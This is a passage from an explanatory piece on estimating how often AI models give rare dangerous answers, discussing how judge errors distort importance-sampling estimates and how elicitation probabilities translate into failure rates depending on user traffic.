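All the methods depend on a reliable judge. Reichherzer and colleagues used automatic code checks, and Kim and colleagues had the correct answers to the maths problems. A judge of cooking advice would make mistakes, and importance sampling can magnify them. In the chicken example, a safe answer has a weight of 1.25, while the dangerous ones have weights below 0.001. If the judge wrongly flags one of the 800 safe answers, the estimate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 740.

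Calculating a failure rate from even an exact elicitation probability requires knowing how often users send the input. Suppose the chicken question has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 on a service with 3 billion messages a day. If one message in 10,000 is that question, about three users a day will get the dangerous answer. If it is one in a million, the answer will appear about once a month. The company can count such messages in its logs, but none of these experiments measured their share of real traffic.
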